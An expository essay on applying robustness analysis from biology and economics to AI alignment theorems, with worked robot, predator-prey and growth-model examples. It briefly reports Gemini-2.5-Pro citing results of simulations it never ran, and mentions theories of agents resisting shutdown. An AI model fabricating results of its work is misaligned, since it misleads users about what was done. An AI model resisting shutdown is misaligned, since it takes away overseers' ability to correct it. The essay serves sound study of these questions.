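# Robustness Analysis of Idealized Models as a Test for Alignment Theory

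## What do alignment theorems assume about AI systems?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and to keep doing so as they become more capable. Theorists working on this problem have proved results about when an agent will seek power, whether it will let people switch it off, and whether a person's preferences can be inferred from their behavior. Nearly all of these results concern agents much simpler than any AI system in use, such as agents that always choose the best action or have unlimited computing time. Robustness analysis tests how far a conclusion depends on such simplifications by changing them and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The biologist Richard Levins and the philosophers William Wimsatt and Michael Weisberg developed it for models in biology.

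### Models and their targets

A scientific model represents a part of the world, which philosophers call its target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the billiard-ball model of a gas as a standard example. Modellers often distort the target on purpose, for example by assuming frictionless planes or all-knowing buyers and sellers, because the real system is too hard to study. An idealization is an assumption that the modeller knows to be false of the target but makes for simplicity.

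A theorem about an idealized model has the form "if an agent has these properties, it will do such-and-such". The proof settles that conditional. It leaves open whether any real system has the properties, and what a system that only roughly has them will do. Getting from the model to the target takes a further step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls translation, and the step can fail even when nobody has made a mistake inside the model. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water can measure its resistance perfectly well. They still can't multiply by a hundred to get the resistance of the ship, because the two quantities stand in a complicated nonlinear relation that needs a study of its own. Alignment theorems need the same kind of translation. (A language model, despite the name, is usually a target here: it is one of the real systems that the theorist's model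 is supposed to represent.)

### A small decision problem

Most alignment theorems share a vocabulary that one toy case can introduce. A warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel. It can go through a tunnel, which takes one step, or by road, which takes three. The tunnel may be blocked, in which case the trip takes five steps: one going in, one coming out and three by road.

The *state* consists of the robot's position and the condition of the tunnel. The available *actions* are taking the tunnel and taking the road. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in each possible situation. Delivery earns a *reward* of 10, and *discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. Delivery is then worth 9.00 through an open tunnel, 7.29 by road, and 5.90 after a wasted trip into a blocked tunnel.

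The robot can't see the tunnel from where it stands, so it has to decide using the probability p that the tunnel is open. The tunnel's expected value is 9.00p + 5.90(1 − p), which is higher than the road's value when p is above about 0.45, so at even odds the robot should take the tunnel.

Now add a warning lamp, which lights 80% of the time when the tunnel is blocked and 20% of the time when it is open. *Bayes' rule* gives the new probability after the robot sees the lamp lit. Multiply the old probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

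P(blocked | lit) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

When the lamp is lit, the tunnel has only a 20% chance of being open and is worth 6.52, so the road is better. When the lamp is dark, the tunnel is worth 8.38 and is the better choice. The *optimal policy*, the one with the highest expected reward, is to take the road when the lamp is lit and the tunnel when it is dark. This policy is worth 7.84 on average, compared with 7.45 for always taking the tunnel.

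Reward stands in here for *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. The usual justification for assigning an agent such numbers is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) restates these axioms for testing language models. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two gambles or hold them equally good, and transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity requires that, for any gamble ranked between two others, the agent holds some mixture of those two equally good. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.

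### The standard idealizations

The robot's arithmetic is correct, and it rests on a good deal that no real robot has. The same assumptions recur throughout alignment theory, though few theorems use all of them:

- Optimal policy: the robot always takes the better route and never slips.
- Unlimited computation: working out the best route costs nothing, even in a warehouse with a million corridors.
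- Exact Bayesian beliefs: the robot starts with coherent probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule without error.
- Complete preferences: between a late parcel and a scratched one, say, the robot either ranks the two or holds them exactly as good as each other.
- Known environment: the list of states leaves nothing out, and the 80% and 20% are right.
- Noise-free training: whatever process produced the robot gave it precisely the intended reward or policy.

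Most current AI agents run on language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then train them further on feedback, and the models can act by writing code or using other software. These agents depart from every assumption on the list, though they depart further from some than from others.

Of the assumptions alignment theorems make about AI systems, those about beliefs and computation are the best measured, and they are hard to separate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models on an invented protein-classification task, with all the probabilities given, and on a game of twenty questions. Models that had to answer without written reasoning broke Bayes' rule in both, and their final success rates were at least 30% lower than those of an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, the models came close to the exact answer on the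 easy version of the protein task. On a harder version, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini-2.5-Pro set up the problem correctly but then reported the output of simulations it had never run. When it could execute code, it matched the Bayesian agent. A theorem that assumes exact beliefs therefore also assumes the computation needed to reach them, which real agents have to do with reasoning and tools.

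The probabilities that models state in separate conversations are often incoherent. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that someone who trusts the stated probabilities would accept and that lose money whatever happens. (Someone who gives 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, would pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets worth 1.) When they asked about related events in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and rule they tested. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma-4-31B. A theorem about "the agent" and its beliefs probably fits one conversation much better than it fits all the copies of a system running at once.

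A model's belief updating can become less Bayesian even within one long conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked models through repeated games and found that their updating was roughly Bayesian in the early rounds but deteriorated as play went on. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the rule. Filbry and colleagues tested mostly mid-sized open models, so the strongest current systems may well be closer to the ideal than the models in their study.

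Studies differ on how well a single ranking describes a language model's preferences, but their findings can all be true. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to the pairwise choices of seven models, and the ranking predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found near-perfect transitivity when twelve models chose between financial assets. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that no single ranking with independent noise could explain, in nearly every combination of model and task. In a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman,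 but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. A ranking that predicts 94% of choices leaves room for structured cycles in the remainder, and it is easier to be consistent when sorting assets by risk and return than when choosing whom a car should hit.

None of this tests completeness in the theorist's sense. Buchanan and Foster report a "completeness index", but it measures only whether the model's output is one of the options offered. They and Chawla and colleagues forced a choice every time, which can't reveal that a ranking is missing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of those two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. This doesn't prove incompleteness, since "equal preference" is compatible with complete preferences and "depends" may only be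 a request for details. But it does suggest that much of the decisiveness in forced-choice data comes from requiring models to choose.

Researchers have measured the last two idealizations less directly. Nobody can list every state that an agent with a web browser might meet, and even much simpler settings pose the same problem. In the twenty-questions game, Filbry and colleagues couldn't list every animal, so they had the model keep a shortlist and revise it each round, which they acknowledge departs from strict Bayesian updating. Classical learning theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, but Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, that web text is nothing like this. The feedback stage adds more noise because, as Chawla and colleagues note, the people who rate a model's answers may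 hold different values.

### Why theorists idealize anyway

One reason is that some of the systems in question don't exist. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from an AI safety company, argues that alignment research is about systems far better at reshaping the world than present ones, and that waiting to experiment on them is dangerous because the first failure could be irreversible. Language-model agents have since weakened the first point by giving theorists capable systems to test ideas on. The second still applies to systems well beyond current ones.

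The other reason is that an unlimited version of a problem can be easier to state. The Alignment Forum entry *Unbounded analysis* uses chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what kind of work a chess program has to do. In the forum thread *Infinite data compute arguments in alignment*, Donald Hobson adds that a good finite algorithm usually approaches some tidy infinite one, which makes the infinite one a sensible place to start.

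The same entry, *Unbounded analysis*, describes two ways this can go wrong. A theorist can assume away the thing that made the problem confusing, or hide it in a symbol that nobody knows how to compute. According to the entry, a warning sign of either mistake is that the theorist's paper was too easy to write.

### Do theorems help?

People have long argued about whether alignment theorems make anyone safer, often on the forums where much alignment theory first appears. Defenders say that when a failure can't be undone, little besides a proof could justify enough confidence, because tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and a very capable system will end up in others. They point out that a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including more powerful versions of the system and attacks that nobody has imagined.

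Sceptics reply that the assumptions are the whole difficulty. One argued that before engineers understood resonance, any proof that bridges were safe against it would have rested on false assumptions, because the bridges weren't safe. A defender answered that a proof of stability under stated limits on outside forces would have covered resonance even if nobody had heard of it, provided somebody checked that the real forces stayed within those limits. Both think a proof is only as reliable as the check on its assumptions, but they disagree about whether anyone can carry out that check for something as complicated as an AI system operating among people.

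Precedents from other fields don't settle whether formal proof will be useful for AI alignment. In the comments on *A brief case for theorems*, a sceptic considered crash tests, burglar alarms and the security of nuclear launch codes, and found no field that relies heavily on formal proof. A reply offered computer security and the protocols that keep cryptocurrency ledgers in agreement as counterexamples. But people designed those systems to a specification, and nobody has written one for what a language model learns.

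Much of the disagreement comes down to whether developers will be able to fail and try again. If they can, data from real systems will probably be a better guide than theory. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on theory, and it will matter more that its assumptions hold. Conjecture, which expects little room for retries, harshly criticizes theorists who assume a limit on an AI's abilities just to make a proof work: "this is not an argument, just a wish."

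### Mathiness

A false assumption does more damage when the mathematics makes it hard to see. Paul Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, accused some economists of a style that looks like mathematical theory but connects its words only loosely to its symbols. His good example is Robert Solow's growth theory, where "capital" refers both to a variable in an equation and to machines and buildings that statisticians can count. His bad example is a paper with an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing observable.

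Another of Romer's cases is closer to the problem with idealized agents. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll had a growth model that needed an implausible assumption. They argued that it was observationally equivalent to a more plausible version in which new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate. The two versions agree on a positive growth rate if time goes to infinity before the arrival rate goes to zero. If the arrival rate goes to zero first, growth is zero. Romer argued that the versions are not equivalent, because any real observation happens at a particular date.

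Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, applied this criticism to machine learning. They described "spurious theorems", which lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claim, and admitted to having written one themselves. Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It included a proof that the method converges on convex problems, where any point that is lowest among its neighbors is also lowest overall, although the paper was mainly about non-convex problems. The proof also turned out to be wrong.

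An alignment paper could do this unintentionally. For example, it might define "cautious" to mean that the warehouse robot takes the road whenever the tunnel is less than 45% likely to be open. The calculations above would then prove that optimal robots are cautious. The theorem would be true, but a warehouse manager would learn nothing from it about whether the robot is careful.

All theory relies on some false assumptions, so these alone don't make a theorem an example of mathiness. *Some thoughts about economic exposition in math and words* (Conversable Economist, 2018) quotes a list of maxims for economists, under which assumptions can be unrealistic but *critical* assumptions can't, and critics should ask how the results would change if the doubtful assumptions were more realistic. Robustness analysis applies this test to each alignment theorem by checking whether the conclusion still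 follows if the agent is good but not optimal, its beliefs are slightly wrong, or some of its preferences are missing.

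## How does robustness analysis work?

Levins proposed robustness analysis in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) because a faithful model of an ecosystem would be useless. He guessed that such a model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. No computer of the time could solve the equations, and the solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a biologist.

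Biologists therefore simplify, but then they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins's answer was to attack the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption and simplify in different ways. If the models still agree, the result doesn't come from a simplification that only one of them makes. Levins called such a result a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". (*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects the phrase to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.)

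One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. His first model had two distinct habitats, and his second had a continuous range of them. Both assumed that a population moves toward whatever arrangement is best for its growth, which Levins admitted wasn't obvious. So he built a third model that specified the genetics, using a single gene with two variants, and a sufficiently varied environment still broadened the niche. We can run the same check on alignment theorems that give the agent an optimal policy, by replacing that policy with a process that may or may not reach it.

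His example of a fragile result is the claim that a species with a higher growth rate will have a smaller average population. He noted that it can be derived from the logistic equation, a standard model of growth with limited resources:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain. r controls how fast the population grows when it is below K, and also how fast it crashes when it is above K. Levins traced the result to the crashes, which nobody had intended r to represent. He also noted that including a term −px, for animals lost to an outside predator, can reverse the result. With K fixed, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 100 and p is 0.2, raising r from 0.4 to 1 raises the population from 50 to 80.

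Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, later set out the logic. Each model combines a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, with a variable part V₁, V₂ and so on, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it holds in some cases. If C implies the result R when combined with each variable part, and the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, then C implies R by itself. In practice they rarely cover every alternative, so the modeller can only conclude that C implies R across the range that somebody has checked. Levins described the aim as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Whether agreement among models is also a reason to believe R is a separate and disputed question.

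Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea well beyond models. Seeing and touching the same object, or measuring the same quantity with two instruments, also checks that a finding doesn't come from the method. Wimsatt's procedure is to analyze several independent routes to a result, look for what stays the same, work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain the cases where it fails.

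He also gave formulas that show why it helps to reach a result by several routes. If each step of a proof has a 1% chance of error, a 50-step proof has only a 61% chance of being free of errors (0.99⁵⁰). Three independent proofs of that length would all contain an error only about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes that the proofs are independent. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly presume that their routes are independent. If three proofs rely on the same mistaken lemma, the second and third give no protection against that mistake. Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* distinguishes Wimsatt's broad notion of robustness from Levins's, which philosophers call derivational robustness. A conclusion is derivationally robust if it survives changes to the assumptions used to derive it, so this is the kind that matters for theorems.

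### Weisberg's four steps

Levins gave examples but no general recipe. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, supplied one with four steps:

1. Examine a varied group of models and find a result that they share, the *robust property*.
2. Find the feature of the models that produces this result, the *common structure*.
3. Interpret both as descriptions of something in the world.
4. Find out which conditions break the link between them.

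The analysis produces a conditional, which Weisberg also calls a robust theorem: other things equal, if the common structure is present, the robust property will be too. In the third step, the modeller translates from the model to the target, which can't be done by mathematics alone. In the fourth step, the modeller gradually replaces the vague phrase "other things equal" with a list of the things that have to be equal.

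### Predators, prey and pesticide

Weisberg's main example began with fish. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, recounts that fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and that fishery statistics showed predatory fish becoming more common relative to their prey. When fishing resumed, the ratio shifted back. (Critics have disputed the statistics.) The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the shift with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had arrived at independently:

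dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey grow at rate r without predators, and a measures how readily predators catch prey. Each catch adds b predators on average, and predators die at rate m.

The two populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle, so the useful quantities are their averages. Dividing the second equation by P turns the left side into the rate of change of ln P, and the right side into abV − m. Over a full cycle P returns to where it started, so ln P has no net change and abV − m must average zero. The average number of prey is therefore m/(ab). Dividing the first equation by V gives, in the same way, an average of r/a predators. Hence:

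average predators / average prey = (r/a) ÷ (m/(ab)) = rb/m

A general pesticide harms both species. It lowers r and raises m, and each change lowers the ratio rb/m. Suppose that r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.2, with populations in any convenient units. On average there are 10 predators and 4 prey, a ratio of 2.5. If the pesticide cuts r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.4, there are 8 of each and the ratio is 1.0. The pesticide has doubled the prey, which hurts a farmer if the prey is the pest. The Volterra principle is that harming both species in this way increases prey relative to predators. Fishing has the same effect as pesticide, which is why the wartime lull in fishing favored the predators.

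The equations are crude. Without predators, for instance, the prey would multiply forever. Weisberg therefore adds *density dependence*, which slows the growth of the prey as they approach a carrying capacity K:

dV/dt = r(1 − V/K)V − aVP

The predator equation is unchanged, so the prey still balance at m/(ab). The predators now balance at (r/a)(1 − V/K), a little lower than before. With K = 100 and the original numbers, there are 9.6 predators to 4 prey, a ratio of 2.4. With the pesticide, there are 7.36 predators to 8 prey, a ratio of 0.92. The pesticide still favors the prey by about as much as before.

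The endless cycles don't survive the same change. In the original equations the populations oscillate forever, and the size of the swings depends only on the starting numbers. With density dependence and the numbers above, each swing near the balance point is about a quarter smaller than the last, and the populations settle down. No finite K is large enough to prevent this. Endless cycling rests on a *knife-edge condition*, one that holds only at an exact value, because it requires density dependence to be exactly zero. (The damping can be extremely slow. With K at a million, the swings would take about 350,000 units of time to halve, and anyone watching the populations would go on seeing cycles.)

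A different change to the model can bring permanent cycles back. Weisberg's third model, which keeps density dependence but also limits how much each predator can eat, can cycle indefinitely. *Resonant noise amplification in a predator-prey model with quasi-discrete generations* (2023) describes a model in which cycles die out if the populations are infinitely large, but small cycles persist once individuals reproduce at random. A conclusion is therefore robust or fragile only with respect to a particular change.

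### The common structure and its limits

The formulas r/a and m/(ab) suggest the common structure, in which the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey grow and the number of prey depends mostly on how fast the predators die. Slowing the prey's growth therefore reduces the number of predators, while killing predators increases the number of prey. Weisberg's robust theorem is that, other things equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators in any system with this structure.

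Räz proved the result for a whole family of models that includes all three of Weisberg's. With suitable units, the ratio of predators to prey at the balance point is r·f(V)/m, where f(V) describes how the growth of the prey depends on their number, V. A pesticide lowers r and raises m. It also raises V, because predators that die faster need more prey to keep up their numbers. If crowding never helps the prey to grow, f(V) can't rise with V, so the ratio has to fall. When a proof like this is available, it is better than a collection of examples, and Räz suggests looking for one whenever models in the same formalism give the same result by similar derivations. Levins had likewise presented multiple models as an aid when no general proof is available.

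The proof also exposed limits that the separate examples hadn't. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman 2008) had stated the principle for any two-species system in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Räz argued that this condition is too broad because it doesn't rule out prey that grow faster per head as their numbers rise, as a small population might. If f(V) rises steeply enough, the ratio at the balance point goes up.

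Räz's second worry is that some of these populations never settle at the balance point. When there is a limit to how much predators can eat, the populations may cycle around that point permanently, and Weisberg gave no argument that their averages match it. The algebra for that model is correct, but it may describe a different quantity from the one a fishery would measure.

### Changing numbers, structures and formalisms

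Weisberg and Reisman distinguish three types of robustness by what the modeller changes. A result has *parameter robustness* if it still holds when the model's numbers change. The Volterra principle has this kind of robustness because lowering r and raising m lowers rb/m whatever positive values they start from. Most results have limits, and Houkes and Vaesen point out in *Robust!* that the natural way to report these is to give the range in which some parameter must stay for the result to hold.

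*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) gives Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as another example. Schelling placed two groups at random on a checkerboard and let people move if too few of their neighbors belonged to their own group. Even when people wanted only a third of their neighbors to be like themselves, they ended up in homogeneous neighborhoods. In a parameter test, a modeler would change the size of the board or the population and see whether the groups still separated.

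A result has *structural robustness* if it survives changes to the model's assumptions themselves, such as adding density dependence. The two types are hard to separate, because a modeller could describe a population without density dependence as one whose density coefficient is zero. Levins objected to treating zero as just another number, because even the smallest nonzero coefficient changes how the population behaves, as it does when it makes the cycles vanish.

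A result has *representational robustness* if it survives a change of formalism. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the differential equations, which track only population totals, with individual-based models, which simulate separate animals in discrete space and time and let chance affect each one. As Houkes and Vaesen describe it, the first attempt failed because one or both species went extinct at every setting, leaving no ratio to measure. Weisberg and Reisman then added a carrying capacity, both species survived, and the Volterra principle reappeared.

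Houkes and Vaesen object that this was never a test, because Weisberg and Reisman took the principle as a requirement for the new model and kept building until they had a model that met it. That seems a little harsh, since a principle about two coexisting species can't be expected to apply where one of them dies out. But anyone who relaxes an assumption in an alignment theorem will also be tempted to adjust the new model until the old conclusion returns. Theorists who do this should report the adjustments, because the conclusion may now depend on them.

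Failing to reproduce a model's findings can be more informative than succeeding. Houkes and colleagues describe how a group led by AnneMarie Borg modelled scientists who exchange arguments. The group used a different formalism from Kevin Zollman's earlier model of communication among scientists, and couldn't reproduce his findings. By comparing the two models, the group identified the assumptions responsible for the difference, and so learned more about which kinds of inquiry Zollman's results apply to.

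### Testing an alignment result

Ecologists had several predator-prey models to compare. An alignment theorem often has only its original model, so the tester has to make the variants. This still counts as robustness analysis, which Houkes and colleagues describe as starting from a single model and generating the others from it.

The test begins with an exact statement of the conclusion and a list of the assumptions behind it. The tester then changes one assumption, preferably one that real AI systems clearly violate, derives the result again, and records one of four verdicts:

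- Holds: the conclusion still follows, though the numbers may differ.
- Weakens: only a less general or less forceful version follows.
- Reverses: the opposite of the conclusion follows.
- Untested: nobody has settled what follows.

The warehouse robot example illustrates all four. The robot earns 7.84 on average with a warning lamp that is right 80% of the time, and 7.45 without the lamp. The conclusion to test is that a robot that can see the lamp earns more than one that can't.

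| Changed assumption | What follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One time in ten, the robot takes the route that it didn't choose | The gain from the lamp shrinks from about 0.4 to about 0.3 | Holds |
| The lamp is right only half the time, and the robot knows this | The robot ignores the lamp and gains nothing, but loses nothing either | Weakens |
| The lamp is right only half the time, and the robot still trusts it at 80% | The robot earns 7.37, less than it would without the lamp | Reverses |
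| The robot can't rank a late parcel against a scratched one | Nobody has specified how such a robot chooses | Untested |

The lamp can help even if the robot isn't optimal, but the robot needs roughly correct beliefs about the lamp. A broken lamp harms the robot only if the robot doesn't know about the fault. A bare statement of the theorem leaves out this sort of information.

The verdict can depend on the wording of the conclusion. "The populations cycle forever" reverses under any amount of density dependence, but "the populations cycle for a thousand years" may hold if K is large enough. If the original proof fails under the new assumption, the conclusion might still be true for another reason, so the verdict stays at "untested" until somebody finds a new proof or a counterexample.

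Changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only when several assumptions change together. In the predator-prey model, adding density dependence ends the cycles, but also limiting the predators' appetite can start them again. An AI agent built on a language model departs from most of the standard idealizations at once, so a theorem that holds under each departure separately could still fail when they occur together.

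## Which assumptions carry the claim, and which only make the mathematics solvable?

Newton's law of gravitation predicts the planets' orbits only if the force weakens with the square of the distance, so the predictions aren't robust to a change in the exponent. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, borrows this case from the philosopher James Woodward to show that fragility can be harmless, since physicists have plenty of evidence that the exponent is 2. The endless cycles in the predator-prey equations also depend on an exact value, but that value is wrong, because no real population can grow without limit. A tester who finds that changing an assumption reverses a conclusion therefore needs to know what the assumption was for.

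### Three reasons to distort a model

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Weisberg sorted idealizations by what justifies them. A *Galilean* idealization is temporary. The modeller can't yet solve the realistic problem, so they solve an easier one and plan to put the complications back later. *De-idealization* means replacing an idealization with something more realistic and deriving the result again. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give the example of Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later. Bohr's energy levels needed only small corrections, and the new model also predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. A Galilean idealization fails if the result no longer holds once the complication is back. It also becomes harder to justify if decades pass and nobody has tried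 to put the complication back, since its only justification was that this would be done later.

A *minimalist* idealization is permanent. The modeller includes only the factors that produced the phenomenon and omits the others, judging that they make no difference. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) quotes a test from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, by which an idealization is harmless if correcting it wouldn't much change the predicted value. A large change would mean the modeller left out something that mattered.

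Some modellers never expect to settle on one model. Levins argued that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. *Multiple-models* idealization is the practice of keeping several incompatible models because each does a different job, as weather forecasters do. It goes wrong when people combine conclusions that rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, one alignment theorem may apply to a robot that knows its reward exactly, and another to a robot that is unsure of it. Both theorems can be useful, but they can't jointly guarantee anything about a single robot, because no robot satisfies both sets of assumptions.

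Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that idealization isn't a unified concept, since each kind has its own justification. Different defenses of an assumption therefore call for different evidence. For example, a theorist who calls the optimal policy a first approximation needs to provide a more accurate one, while a theorist who thinks an agent's goals matter but not its mistakes needs to provide evidence that the mistakes are unimportant.

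### What an assumption does inside the model

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, sort a model's assumptions by the job they do:

- *Substantive* assumptions (they write "substantial") describe the mechanism that the modeller thinks is at work in the world. The modeller hopes that these are true.
- *Galilean* assumptions set aside an influence that the modeller knows to be real, such as friction, in order to isolate the mechanism.
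- *Tractability* assumptions make the mathematics solvable. They are usually false, and the modeller hopes that this doesn't affect the result.

The word "Galilean" is confusing here because Weisberg uses it for a simplification the modeller means to correct, while Kuorikoski and colleagues use it for an influence left out on purpose, perhaps permanently. Their sense is closer to what Weisberg calls minimalist idealization.

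Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Firms want to be near a large market because transport costs money, but firms that crowd together drive down each other's profits. In the model, industry concentrates when economies of scale are high, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. This assumption combines a substantive claim, that moving goods over distance costs money, with the melting, which makes the model tractable.

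Later economists made transport costs linear and replaced Krugman's formula for consumers' tastes at the same time. In their model, industry still concentrates under much the same conditions, but Krugman's conclusion that a temporary shock can permanently affect where industry settles no longer holds.

Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that a result's dependence on an assumption is a real problem only when the assumption was made for tractability, because this suggests that the result is an artefact of the mathematics. If the result depends on a substantive assumption, the modeller has learned something about what produces it. That seems right when the aim is to understand a mechanism, but it is too lenient for a theorem meant to show that a robot is safe. A guarantee that disappears as soon as the robot can slip isn't much help, even if the theorist excluded slipping on purpose.

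Tractability assumptions are easy to overlook in computing. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) point out in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* that a system's social effects can depend on obscure caveats that come from the technique used to solve a problem rather than from the model of the problem.

An older typology helps with a different question, which is how much a theorist is claiming. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, was answering Milton Friedman's dictum that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave thought that Friedman had run together three types of assumption, and "the robot never slips" could be any of them:

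- As a *negligibility* assumption, it means that slips hardly matter. If the robot takes the wrong route one time in a hundred, its average reward falls only from 7.84 to 7.83.
- As a *domain* assumption, it means that the theorem covers only robots that never slip. This is safe, but there may be no such robots.
- As a *heuristic* assumption, it is a step in working out the theory, and slips come in later. Fuller describes how Newton treated each planet as if it were alone with the sun, because the mathematics for several planets didn't exist yet.

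A theorist can easily present a result as if slips were negligible and then, when somebody objects, say that it applies only to cases without slips.

### The alignment assumptions one by one

These typologies come from philosophers' work on economics, biology and physics, and the classification below applies them to alignment theory. Alignment theorists rarely label their assumptions this way, so a theorist could fairly reply that they meant an assumption differently.

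**An optimal policy** can be a limit that real agents approach as training improves. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the route it didn't choose with probability e. The warning lamp then adds 0.383(1 − 2e) to its average reward. This gain falls to zero only when e reaches 1/2, and it approaches the perfect robot's gain smoothly as e shrinks, so the optimal policy is a reasonable limit for this conclusion.

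The claim that training produces optimal agents can also be substantive. Suppose a robot was trained in a warehouse where the tunnel was always open. It has learned to take the tunnel whatever the lamp shows, so the lamp has no value to it. A single slip rate can't describe this robot, because all of its mistakes happen when the lamp is lit. Finding out whether training produces robots like this requires training some and observing them, not more algebra.

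The optimal policy may instead be a convenience, since theorists can define it in one line but nobody can write down the policy that a particular training run will produce. In that case, the sensible test is to try other convenient rules. A robot that picks at random among routes worth at least 7 still gains about 0.19 from the lamp. If the threshold is 6, it gains nothing, because both routes always qualify.

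Whether a claim depends on the assumption of unlimited computation varies with the conclusion. If an observer with unlimited computing time can't work out a person's preferences from their behavior, then a slower observer with the same information can't either, so the result holds without the assumption. But if the conclusion is that an agent will find the safest plan, it may depend mainly on the unlimited computing time. Theorists who assume unlimited computation only to state a problem clearly are making what Weisberg calls a Galilean idealization, a simplification to be replaced later with a more realistic version.

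**Exact Bayesian beliefs.** Like Krugman's iceberg, this assumption often has a substantive part and a convenient part. Some proposals for agents that accept correction rely on the agent being unsure what people want and learning it from their behavior. The uncertainty is substantive because it is supposed to produce the good behavior, while the exactness mostly lets the theorist calculate. A robot that treats the 80% lamp as only 70% reliable isn't exact, but it makes all the same choices. A robot that starts out certain that the tunnel is open will ignore the lamp even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly, because the rule can't raise a probability of zero.

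**Complete preferences.** Some theorists think completeness is part of the reason agents would resist shutdown, and propose building agents without it. In that argument the assumption is clearly substantive, though it can look like a mere convenience that lets the theorist assign a number to each outcome. It is also hard to treat as a limit, since it isn't obvious what "almost complete" would mean. Counting the unranked pairs gives a missing ranking between two brands of parcel tape the same weight as one between obeying an order and ignoring it.

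If the known-environment assumption is read as a domain assumption, the result doesn't cover any agent with a web browser. Theorists who still apply it to such agents are treating the states they didn't list as negligible, which requires evidence about how often those states come up and how much is at stake in them.

Theorists often assume noise-free training to isolate another problem, such as whether a well-chosen reward would be enough to make an agent safe. This assumption does little to weaken a pessimistic conclusion, because if an agent with exactly the intended reward would still cause trouble, there is no particular reason to expect random training errors to fix it. But before relying on an optimistic conclusion, someone has to add training errors back into the model and check that the conclusion still holds.

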